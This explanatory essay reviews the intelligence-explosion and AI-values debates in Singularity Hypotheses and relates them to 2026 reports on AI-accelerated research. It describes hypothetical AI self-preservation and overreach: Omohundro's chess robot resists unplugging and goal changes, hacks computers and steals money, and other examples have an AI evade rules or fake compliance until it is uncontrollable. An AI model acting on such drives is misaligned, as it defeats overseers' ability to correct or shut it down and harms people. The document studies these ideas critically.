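The case for the second claim starts from seven advantages of machines, including size and speed. A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, while a machine could fill a warehouse. As a rough guide to what extra size might achieve, Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out that human brains are about 3.5 times as large as those of chimpanzees, and that brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.35 among people. That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ, so it is weak evidence that size alone makes much difference. On speed, nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres a second, and neurons fire so slowly that the brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence.

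A larger machine is not necessarily more intelligent under the authors' definition, which divides what an agent can achieve (its optimisation power) by the resources it uses. If a machine doubles its hardware and achieves 50% more, its optimisation power rises but its intelligence falls by a quarter. A commenter on Muehlhauser's draft raised this objection, and the authors concede in a footnote to the published chapter that extra hardware adds optimisation power, not intelligence. Machines could therefore come to dominate the world's research without becoming more intelligent by this definition.

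Copying matters more in practice. Education improves one person, but if one AI becomes 10% better at earning money per dollar of hardware, its owner can replace all the other AIs with copies of it. The authors compared this to a pharmacy chain that improves its ordering system once and installs it in more than 4,000 shops. Copies that share a goal, which they called a "copy clan", would also avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient. If its work can be split up, a copy clan could use a hundredfold rise in income to buy a hundred times as many productive hours in a day, which a person can't do.

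The physicist David Deutsch saw nothing special in this, since the world already has billions of general intelligences. The reply on the LessWrong page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative on their own. A reader of Muehlhauser's draft made a better objection, pointing out that identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. The reader wrote that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics", because they would all follow up the same references and neglect the same ideas.

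Researchers still use the copying argument. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that the biggest innovations in AI come from fewer than a hundred top researchers, and that a company might one day add thousands or millions of copies to them. Large numbers of copies now exist. Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At OpenAI, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour by mid-August 2026. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, this would be equivalent to quadrupling the research staff. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much as these figures, because research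 has many other potential bottlenecks.

The remaining advantages depend more on how people build the machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought digital minds would be easy to edit, because an experimenter could adjust the excitability of simulated neurons or change the source code of a transparent AI. They also thought programmers could make machines far more rational than people, who fall well short of the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. But the abilities of today's models are stored in billions of learned numbers that nobody can edit like source code, and developers mostly change a model's behaviour by training it further.

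### The feedback loop

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that machines would use these advantages to improve themselves because self-improvement is an instrumental goal, one that is useful for reaching almost any other goal. Whatever its final goal, an AI will achieve more of it by surviving, keeping its goals unchanged, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, its pursuit of greater intelligence may set off a feedback loop in which the machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Several AIs might also work together on the next generation.

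In today's version of the loop, people still build the next model, but current models help by writing code, designing experiments and evaluating results. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September 2026 that the company was already seeing this loop, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The companies supply the motive, so the machine doesn't need to want anything, and one of the chapter's more speculative steps is unnecessary.

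The loop requires that the gains don't shrink too fast. If each gain is half the last, the machine levels off. Muehlhauser and Salamon didn't estimate the size of the gains. They also declined to discuss how fast the takeoff would be or whether it would end with one superintelligence or several, calling these issues complex.

Salamon and Bostrom's January 2011 proposal for the chapter, *The Intelligence Explosion*, had been bolder. It gave four reasons to expect a fairly rapid transition: software can run faster on faster hardware, people can copy it, they can edit and test it quickly, and it can improve itself. Salamon and Bostrom judged that slower takeoffs made up a comparatively small but not negligible share of the possible scenarios. They also cited earlier jumps in growth. In early prehistory, humanity's productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another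 million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC that much growth took two centuries, and by 2011 the world economy grew by that much every ninety minutes. They concluded only that the present pace of technology doesn't guarantee the future pace, not that AI will cause another jump.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The chapter's most useful remark about speed is in another footnote, which draws on work by Hanson. When AI can do 10% of the tasks in designing AI, the other 90% are bottlenecks. Going from 98% to 99% increases the speed much more than going from 50% to 51%, and going from 99% to 100% removes the human bottleneck.

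If tasks are done one after another and automated tasks take no time, having AI do a share *f* of the work cuts the total time to 1 − *f* of the original, so the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. This is a case of Amdahl's law in computer science. The last column of the table below instead assumes that machines do the automated tasks ten times as fast as people.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if automated tasks take no time | Speed-up if machines are ten times as fast |
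|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

In the middle column, almost all of the speedup comes at the end, so AI research could look fairly normal until automation was nearly complete and then accelerate enormously. In the last column, the final speedup is much smaller because the machines' own working time becomes the constraint. Which column is closer to the truth depends on how much of that time goes to work such as training runs, whose length is set by the available chips.

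Figures from the leading companies in 2026 show the same gap between automating tasks and speeding up the whole process. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). Engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought these figures probably overstated the gain. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had seen the company's internal data, estimated a much smaller effect on the progress of the models themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between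 March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI.

According to Infobae, Anthropic calculated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90%. If that 26% took no human time and everything else went at its old pace, the work would go 1.35 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. Help with the tasks that people still lead could account for some of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which supports the chapter's argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to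 check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Google's AlphaEvolve illustrates a bottleneck: it sped up one routine in the training of Gemini by 23%, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, as Playtech reported. The routine must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI was writing more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's work. If the other 12% took no time, coding would go only 1.14 times as fast, which would be hard to detect in benchmark scores. A month later, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless credited recursive self-improvement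 with its faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), but no measurement backs his remark.

The remaining tasks are concentrated in certain kinds of work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Generating ideas has been even harder to automate. OpenAI's pre-training researchers attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Two months later, they said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One researcher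 had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

### Hanson on "value totalitarians"

Hanson's commentary on the chapter is less than two pages long and leaves most of the forecasting alone, because he thought it made little difference to the authors' worries. As in his reply to Chalmers, he saw a conflict between generations, and here he explained its growth by three historical trends. Humanity's total power has grown, that growth has sped up in a few big jumps from primates to humans to farmers to industry, and values have changed, faster whenever power grew faster. Since lifespans haven't become shorter, each lifetime now includes more change, and older people increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

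To show that AI adds little to this, Hanson quoted the chapter's warning about machines that don't preserve what humans value, replacing each mention of machines or AI with "[descendants]". The passage still makes sense. In his view, it hardly matters whether descendants are machines or "biological meat", or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength, because their power and different values are enough to cause the conflict.

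Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to pass human values on to AI far more reliably than parents pass theirs on to children. They doubted that emulated brains, or AIs produced by an evolutionary process, would have a clear place to specify goals. They preferred a transparent AI with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by desirability, although they thought it extraordinarily difficult to write one that captured human values. They also wanted safety research to get ahead of capabilities research. They argued that confining an AI or limiting it to answering questions might only delay the danger, since other teams would soon build systems with fewer safeguards. They thought a Friendly AI with enough of a head start could permanently prevent that.

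Hanson called people with such aims "value totalitarians". Just as political totalitarians control institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change, and give up economic growth to do so, value totalitarians would control everything that affects values and hold back the growth of humanity's power until that control was complete. He doubted that this could work, because transparent AI would have to be an early and efficient kind of AI, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. He also distrusted the concentration of power that even an attempt would need. People teach their children values, he noted, but find it revolting when a child is too thoroughly brainwashed to question them. He still conceded at the end that the approach deserved a place among the options.

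The chapter partly answers Hanson in a footnote about his earlier article on Chalmers. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that a transfer of power to superintelligent machines differs from past conflicts between generations because it could wipe out the whole human species, not just particular peoples. This difference is real, and calling the machines "descendants" hides it. A generation that fails to pass on its values normally still has grandchildren, but if machines replaced humanity, nobody would have any unless the machines counted as children. Hanson was willing to count them, so the two sides partly disagreed about who humanity's heirs are. But the risk of extinction doesn't answer his objection about power. If one team has to stop all the others, everyone else must trust that team, however bad the alternative is.

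Events have so far supported Hanson's view on feasibility. The early, efficient form of AI turned out to be opaque, and several companies are competing near the front. Current proposals are more modest than the plan he attacked. ETV Bharat reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown would also sacrifice some growth in capability, but it requires neither total control over values nor a single winner, so Hanson's label doesn't fit it.

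### Sandberg's list of limits

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven possible limits. At a recent workshop, some people had been confident that the process would be too fast for society to adapt, while others had been confident that it would be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. Loosemore and Goertzel replied with their essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which they put on the IEET's website that March, two years before the book came out.

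Loosemore and Goertzel defined an intelligence explosion by its size, as a rise in AI from human level (1H) to 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, they wrote, a machine could go from school physics to relativity in a day. They didn't require the rise to be fast, and thought that even one lasting a century would be "an explosion of sorts". Allowing that much time makes their conclusion much easier to reach. A thousandfold rise over a century is about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years, and computer hardware had improved much faster than that for decades.

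| Possible limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | Human-level AI would change the economy so much that the earlier growth rate would become irrelevant. |
| Investment | Companies and rival governments would rush to pay for it, as the United States did for the Apollo programme. |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster ways to experiment. |
| Software complexity | An AI that couldn't improve its software could still move to faster hardware. |
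| Hardware demands | If the first system needed a supercomputer, copying would start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper. |
| Bandwidth | AIs could divide up the research and would rarely have to wait for each other. Within one AI, signals could go much faster than in a brain before the connections became overloaded. |
| Light-speed delays | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could be a thousand times faster before this mattered. |

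The authors were right about investment. Funding for general AI was weak in 2011, and they had to argue that the shortage wouldn't last. Alphabet alone planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, according to Mint. The money also came earlier than their argument required, since they had claimed only that investors would respond to a working human-level system or a convincing prototype.

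Their answer on hardware should have distinguished between training a model and running it. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but the finished model can run on a small part of it. Thousands of copies can therefore start work soon after training ends, much as the authors hoped. But the next generation needs another huge training run, which copies of the current model can't skip, so new generations can arrive slowly even when copying is easy.

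Loosemore and Goertzel's reply about software is their weakest. Processor clock speeds had largely stopped rising several years before the essay appeared, and most later gains in hardware came from doing more operations in parallel. In the LessWrong discussion *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, one commenter complained that they had hardly addressed software complexity. Another pointed out that an AI would have to invent its faster hardware with the intelligence it already had, just as human engineers do, and nobody calls their progress an explosion. Software has been less of an obstacle than Sandberg feared. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an early example from chess, where the program Deep Junior played in 2003 at the level IBM's Deep Blue had reached six years earlier, with a hundredth of the computing power. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies.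 So Loosemore and Goertzel were probably right that complexity wouldn't stop the process, but their fallback argument about clock speed doesn't support that conclusion.

### Would the limits have to coincide?

Slow experiments were the most serious item on the list, and Loosemore and Goertzel gave them the most space. They conceded that some experiments might take just as long however intelligent the researchers were, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they noted that research companies complained about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about natural processes being too slow. If a shortage of scientists was holding research back, it would be a strange coincidence for experiments to have reached their maximum speed at the same time. More scientists would surely find some faster methods, so research must still be short of any hard limit.

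The survey chapters applied the same reasoning to signal speed. Evolution had to build brains from cells and fluids, and silicon was never an alternative, so it would be a bizarre coincidence if brains were already as fast as the speed of light allows. The argument works well here, and the numbers support it even without the appeal to coincidence. A nerve signal travelling at 75 metres a second takes about two thousandths of a second to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light crosses a 100-metre warehouse in about one six-thousandth of that time.

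For research, the argument is much less convincing, because people choose how much of each input to buy. A company with too few scientists for its equipment hires scientists, and one with too little equipment buys more. A company that manages its budget well will therefore run short of both at about the same time. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers who keep ten machines fully occupied. If it got a thousand researchers for free, they would find some better ways to use the machines, but most of them would soon be waiting for a machine.

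AI companies seem to be in roughly this position, with computing power as the equipment. OpenAI said that compute also limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute and people are both scarce.

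Sandberg's list also omits diminishing returns, which could set in even with unlimited money and instant experiments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a version of this problem, suggesting that good designs might be so rare among the possible ones that no search method could reliably find them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates the physical limits on software, chip technology and chip production, and notes that progress could slow long before reaching any of them. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted to "irreducible uncertainty" early in their chapter and warned against conclusions that seem too firm, but by the end they thought that the step from a human-level AI that understands its own design to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Showing that physical limits are far away isn't enough to support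 that conclusion.

### Must an AI understand its own design?

In his commentary on Loosemore and Goertzel, the professional futurist Peter Bishop left the technical details to others and examined their assumptions. He thought many cooperating AIs were more likely to start an explosion than the single machine Loosemore and Goertzel seemed to have in mind. He also questioned how fast it would happen, because he knew of only one presumed case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence, and it had taken some 50,000 years. "Explosive development? Who knows?" he wrote, and compared the dispute to counting angels on the head of a pin. But the 50,000 years are a poor guide, since nobody was trying to build AI for nearly all of that time.

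Bishop mainly objected to what Loosemore and Goertzel called the one "absolute prerequisite" for an explosion, that an AI must be intelligent enough to understand its own design. He replied that humans don't understand their own design, and that they might build an AI without understanding how its intelligence works. The AI might not understand it either. He gave the example of neural networks, which learn powerfully without containing a program that anyone could read. His claim that it was literally impossible to understand why such networks make their judgements went too far, since researchers can now explain some of what happens inside them. But he described the machines of 2026 better than the chapter did, because engineers know how they train a model and know much less about how the trained model arrives at a particular answer.

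A model can write training code, launch experiments and compare the results without understanding the network it helps to improve, just as its human colleagues do. Its lack of self-understanding therefore doesn't make an explosion less likely in the way Bishop's criticism might suggest, but it does slow the work down. An AI that doesn't understand its own design well enough to predict which changes would help has to try them out, and each trial takes computing power and time.

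## How did philosophers of machine ethics answer the chapters on AI values?

Muehlhauser and Salamon planned to give AI human values before it grew too powerful to correct, a plan Hanson attacked as an attempt to control values. Three chapters in Part II of the book by Eden and colleagues discuss how hard giving AI human values would be: one by Muehlhauser and Helm, one by Yudkowsky, and one by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with his own company, Self-Aware Systems.

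Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally, was already an academic field. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach had written one of its main books, *Moral Machines* (2009). They answered Omohundro together, and Allen answered Yudkowsky alone. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú answered Muehlhauser and Helm.

### A genie that does exactly as told

Muehlhauser and Helm began by dropping the word "intelligence", because people like intelligence and tend to assume that an intelligent being has other good qualities too. The AI researcher Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs, but a pattern among humans is weak evidence about a mind with a different design. Muehlhauser and Helm instead used the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they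 are, in many kinds of environment. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would be extremely good at that, but it would have no reason to be honest or to decide that it had made enough. Bostrom (2012) presented the same idea in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will*, as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

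In the chapter's main thought experiment, a genie announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders literally. They expected a superoptimizer, like the genie, to have enormous power and no common sense. They then considered several instructions it might be given.

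| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny digital minds that endlessly repeat one extremely pleasant experience |
| Maximise human pleasure | Rewire people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as possible |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Change people's desires to ones that are easy to satisfy |
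| Pursue a goal within fixed rules | Find loopholes, delete the rules from its code, or build another machine without them |

The last row assumes that the rules get in the way of some other goal. A machine whose only goal was to follow its rules would have no reason to escape them, so Muehlhauser and Helm needed a separate argument, which was that words such as "harm" and "human" are too ambiguous to specify. They also admitted that they couldn't show that every moral theory would fail, and left thirteen more, including Kant's ethics and virtue ethics, for readers to test. Most of the theories they examined closely require an agent to maximise something, and disastrous outcomes are easiest to construct for theories of that kind.

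### Why people can't just say what they want

Muehlhauser and Helm didn't want to rely on thought experiments alone, so they turned to psychology. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then asked each man to explain his choice while looking at the photograph he had picked, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few men noticed the switch, and some who had picked a solemn face said they liked the woman's smile.

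Patients do something similar after surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. When researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and left. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, hadn't seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited studies in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint stink or a feeling of cleanliness affected moral judgments or behaviour. Psychologists have since had trouble repeating some results of this kind, so these studies deserve less weight.

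These experiments show that people are bad at explaining their own choices, but not that human values are complex, since a simple value could be just as hidden. The evidence from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, is more relevant. Neurons encode the expected value of the available actions in how fast they fire, but at least two systems contribute to that value: a "model-free" system that repeats whatever brought a reward before, and a "model-based" system that plans by predicting the results of actions. The value the brain gives an object also shifts with what a person is looking at and whether they think they own it.

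Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommended ideal preference theories, which hold that what matters is what people would want if they were fully informed and had consistent desires. Someone who craves cake but wishes she didn't might lose the craving under those conditions. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a version for machines called coherent extrapolated volition, which would give an AI the wishes humanity would have if people "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that extrapolated values would be simpler than present ones, and so easier to build into a machine.

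Economists struggle to work out a person's utility function from choices because the choices are inconsistent. An earlier algorithm had treated the inconsistencies as random errors. As a starting point, Muehlhauser and Helm proposed using neuroscience to predict when the model-free system, which acts from habit, overrides the model-based system, which plans, and then recovering the values of the planning system alone. This might be useful for a dieter who reaches for cake out of habit. But a person may also help strangers out of habit and be glad of it on reflection, so the planning system can't automatically count as the real self. Muehlhauser and Helm called their proposal only a preliminary step and left open whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and whether anyone could run the process without doing harm.

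### Vallverdú: no ethics to find

Vallverdú accepted the term "superoptimizer" and thought the singularity a very plausible prospect. But he could accept "not a single concept, line or idea related to ethics" in the chapter, mainly because he thought ethics has no universal foundation. In his view, every community has its own moral code, built on different basic concepts and derived from culture and opinion rather than truth. People could agree on a minimal set of shared rules or invent a new ethics for machines, but they could not discover a true one.

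This only partly answers Muehlhauser and Helm, who explicitly set aside the dispute over whether morality has a foundation and asked what people would want after reflection. Vallverdú's point about disagreement is harder to avoid, because their proposal works best if different people's extrapolated values converge. Their example of convergence is a worshipper of Jesus and a worshipper of Allah who both learn that neither exists, which assumes an answer to the question on which the two believers disagree with Muehlhauser and Helm. If better information left the religious disagreement in place, or if people with the same facts still wanted different things, somebody would have to decide whose wishes counted.

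Vallverdú also objected that Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter ignored the body. He argued that a creature's body shapes its emotions and what it can want, so superoptimizers with different bodies would have their own ethics. This argument supports Muehlhauser and Helm's worry that machines won't share human values by default. It would defeat their solution only if a machine's body determined its goals so firmly that programmers couldn't set them. Vallverdú made nearly that claim, but gave no evidence from any machine.

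### Yudkowsky's two ways to fail

In "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", Yudkowsky warned against predicting what "AIs" in general will do, because possible minds vary far more than human ones. He called one common mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the machine would also have to want to bake them. The task for engineers is to choose a powerful "optimization process" and give it the right target. Engineers might know where a superintelligence was heading without knowing its route, just as a passenger in a strange city can predict that a friend will get them to the airport without predicting each turn.

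Yudkowsky divided failures into two overlapping kinds. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who makes an AI enforce communism, believing this will make people happy. Because the programmer specified the means instead of the end, the AI can't change course when it learns that communism doesn't make people happy. A technical failure is code that doesn't do what its programmers think it does.

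Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It correctly classified a second batch that they had kept back as a test, but then did no better than chance for the Pentagon. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In a footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that the story "may be apocryphal", because he couldn't find a first-hand report. Muehlhauser and Helm repeated the story without that warning, quoting a 1992 version in which the tanks appear on the sunny day. The swapped weather is another reason to treat it as folklore, although networks do learn misleading patterns of this kind.

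Yudkowsky was actually criticising a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then to value it. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because it could see smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and it could resist correction. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tanks didn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, and he pointed to his later design, in which the machine learns what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then make tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

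### Allen: "buy low, sell high"

Allen found no fault with the advice to choose the right target and to beware of systems that work only where engineers have tested them. But he compared it to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is true but doesn't help anyone choose which shares to buy. He remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier. If its lesson was not to rely on the standard method of training neural networks, he wrote, it was hardly new. Real engineers modify existing designs and test them repeatedly, so he wanted to know which designs a builder of Friendly AI should start from.

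The chapter comes closest to answering Allen's complaint in a passage on proof. Engineers use computer-checked proofs to verify chips with 155 million transistors, and Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way, so that its goals survived many rounds of self-modification. But he said he wouldn't explore the idea in detail, and proving that goals stay the same doesn't help in choosing them, so the complaint remains unanswered.

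Allen also noticed that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although many books and articles had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. The reference list still gives a 2007 book on general AI as forthcoming. The gap exists because much of the text was old. The LessWrong page *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes the cheesecake passage from a 2006 paper, and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, was already defending the criticism of Hibbard by email that June. Yudkowsky had published the longer version in the 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks. The text's age doesn't excuse the gap in a book whose editors wanted a scientific assessment.

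Allen's most important objection was to the phrase "flash forward to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent". Yudkowsky didn't explain how the AI would become superhuman, and Allen thought the risks depended on how it did. A superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one that grew out of military robots, and explicit reasoning might fail differently from learned behaviour.

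The speed of the change also matters. If returns on cognitive reinvestment are low and machines improve slowly, programmers may catch a machine faking smiles in some small way while they can still retrain it. If returns are high, the machine may pass from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests. Slow progress would give people more chances to discover the problem, though a machine might still show no sign of it until it had the power to act on it. The 2008 version goes on to discuss how fast intelligence might increase, but the chapter Allen reviewed leaves this out.

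### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro tried to use economics to predict the motives of AI systems. A robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents, for example, has a reason to stop people unplugging it, because it could then play no more chess. It has similar reasons to stop people changing its goal, to improve its own code, to break into other computers for more processing power and to steal money for chess books. Omohundro called these motives "drives", though nobody built them into the robot. They are the instrumental goals that Muehlhauser and Salamon expected almost any AI to have.

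The argument treats the robot as a rational agent with a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes, and a set of probabilities *P* for what each action will lead to. For each action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. No real machine can do this fully. With *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* time steps, the straightforward calculation takes roughly *N* × *S*ᴺ × *A*ᴺ computational steps, or 10²¹ if all three are ten. So Omohundro described "rationally shaped" systems, which are as close to rational as their computing power allows. He ranked them from machines that always do the same thing, through those that learn and deliberate, to those that redesign themselves.

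Omohundro expected extra computing power to help a system less as it became more intelligent, because early additions capture the main structure of its environment and later ones add only nuances. Eventually the system would be fully rational and gain nothing from more computing power. This is a case of diminishing returns and so bears on the dispute over returns, although it concerns how well a machine achieves a given goal in a given environment, not how well it designs successors.

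For safety, Omohundro suggested first building machines that engineers could prove would stay within narrow limits, such as a fixed energy budget, and then using them to help design more powerful ones. He compared the early machines to the scaffolding that holds up a stone building until it can stand. He argued that banning particular acts wouldn't be enough, because a chess robot made averse to going within ten feet of a cash machine would still rob people from just outside that distance.

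### Allen and Wallach: squirrels and bacteria

Allen and Wallach agreed that machines need careful design but disputed nearly everything else. They first challenged the assumption that computers would soon match the brain's computing power. They wrote that nobody knows how much computing power the brain has, since even the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has up to a thousand types of receptor whose function is unknown. They argued that intelligence also depends on how the parts fit together. In their view, IBM's Watson was not shown to be more intelligent than a squirrel by doing things a squirrel can't, since a tractor can do such things too.

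Omohundro had argued that natural selection makes animals more rational, because rivals exploit any irrationality. Allen and Wallach thought this untestable, and asked how anyone would find out whether today's squirrels were more rational than their ancestors. They also thought the selfish utility-maximiser of twentieth-century economics was no longer credible as the best guide to behaviour, since even bacteria cooperate. They wanted designers to study how moral behaviour had evolved in real, embodied creatures, and to take seriously the simple rules of thumb that often serve animals better than elaborate calculation.

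Their charge that Omohundro had committed Yudkowsky's cheesecake fallacy is unfair. He gave the robot a motive for stealing, that money helps it win at chess, and didn't claim it would steal just because it could. Their doubt that theft would maximise the robot's expected utility is more reasonable. A thief may get caught, and a robot among people who can switch it off might win more games by behaving well. But that argument depends on people staying strong enough to punish the robot. Cooperation among bacteria doesn't show how a machine would treat beings far weaker than itself.

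Allen and Wallach seem to have read an earlier draft of Omohundro's chapter. They give it a different title and attack him for a view about a "cooperative drive", a phrase that doesn't appear in the printed version. There, Omohundro describes a "peace-seeking drive" in agents that don't expect to win a fight, and recommends a 2011 book on the evolution of human cooperation. The printed chapter therefore contains more on cooperation than their commentary suggests, but still no experiment on a machine.

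### Two literatures

None of the authors replied to these commentaries in the book. In February 2013, Omohundro posted extracts from a forthcoming journal article. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro 2013) kept his model of rationally shaped systems, and *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro 2013) restated the plan for safety. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) restated the general case in a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. Yudkowsky argued with critics in his emails to Hibbard and his commentary on the slowdown hypothesis, but in the book he did not answer Allen's question about designs.

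The Institute's supporters knew about the gap between machine ethics and Friendly AI research. When a draft history of Friendly AI appeared on LessWrong as *FAI FAQ draft*, one reader asked, "Does the machine ethics literature cite friendly AI literature?" The commentaries are evidence that specialists would read the work closely when editors asked them to. Allen's commentary showed that Friendly AI research also neglected the machine ethics literature.

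Allen's complaint about old sources doesn't apply to Muehlhauser and Helm, who cited work up to 2012, including Wallach and Allen's book and a 2006 paper on machine ethics by Moor, one of the volume's editors. They also offered a research programme, so "buy low, sell high" would be too harsh a criticism. But they assumed superhuman AI and referred readers elsewhere for the argument, so the same objection about missing steps could be made against them. Vallverdú granted them the singularity and didn't pursue that objection.

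Muehlhauser and Helm also took only a paragraph to reject much of the field, the work on machines that learn moral principles from examples. Their main objection was that a machine might learn the wrong pattern, as in the tank story. Several machine ethicists had already built such programs, and Good himself had suggested in 1982 giving a machine many examples of ethical behaviour and of discussions of ethics, from which it would form its own theories. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument. This is much closer to Good's suggestion than to a utility function read from the brain, though the danger of learning the wrong pattern remains.

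## What are returns on cognitive reinvestment, and why call them an open problem?

How long programmers would have to correct a machine's values depends on how fast the machine improves, a question debated in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In "The Slowdown Hypothesis", Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists in Messina, accepted that people might one day build human-like machines but expected progress to slow on the way. Yudkowsky replied in a commentary that their curve of slowing progress contradicts the evolution of the human brain, and that nobody had even tried to build a realistic model in which an intelligence explosion does not happen. Yudkowsky (2013) then set out what a realistic model would need in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

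### The slowdown hypothesis

Plebe and Perconti treated intelligence as a collection of separate processes, such as detecting motion or recognising faces. A machine scores *b* on each process, from 0 for no ability to 1 for full ability. The distance *D* between the machine and full intelligence is the sum of the shortfalls, 1 − *b*, over all the processes researchers are working on. Research raises each score towards 1, so *D* would shrink to zero if the list of processes stayed the same.

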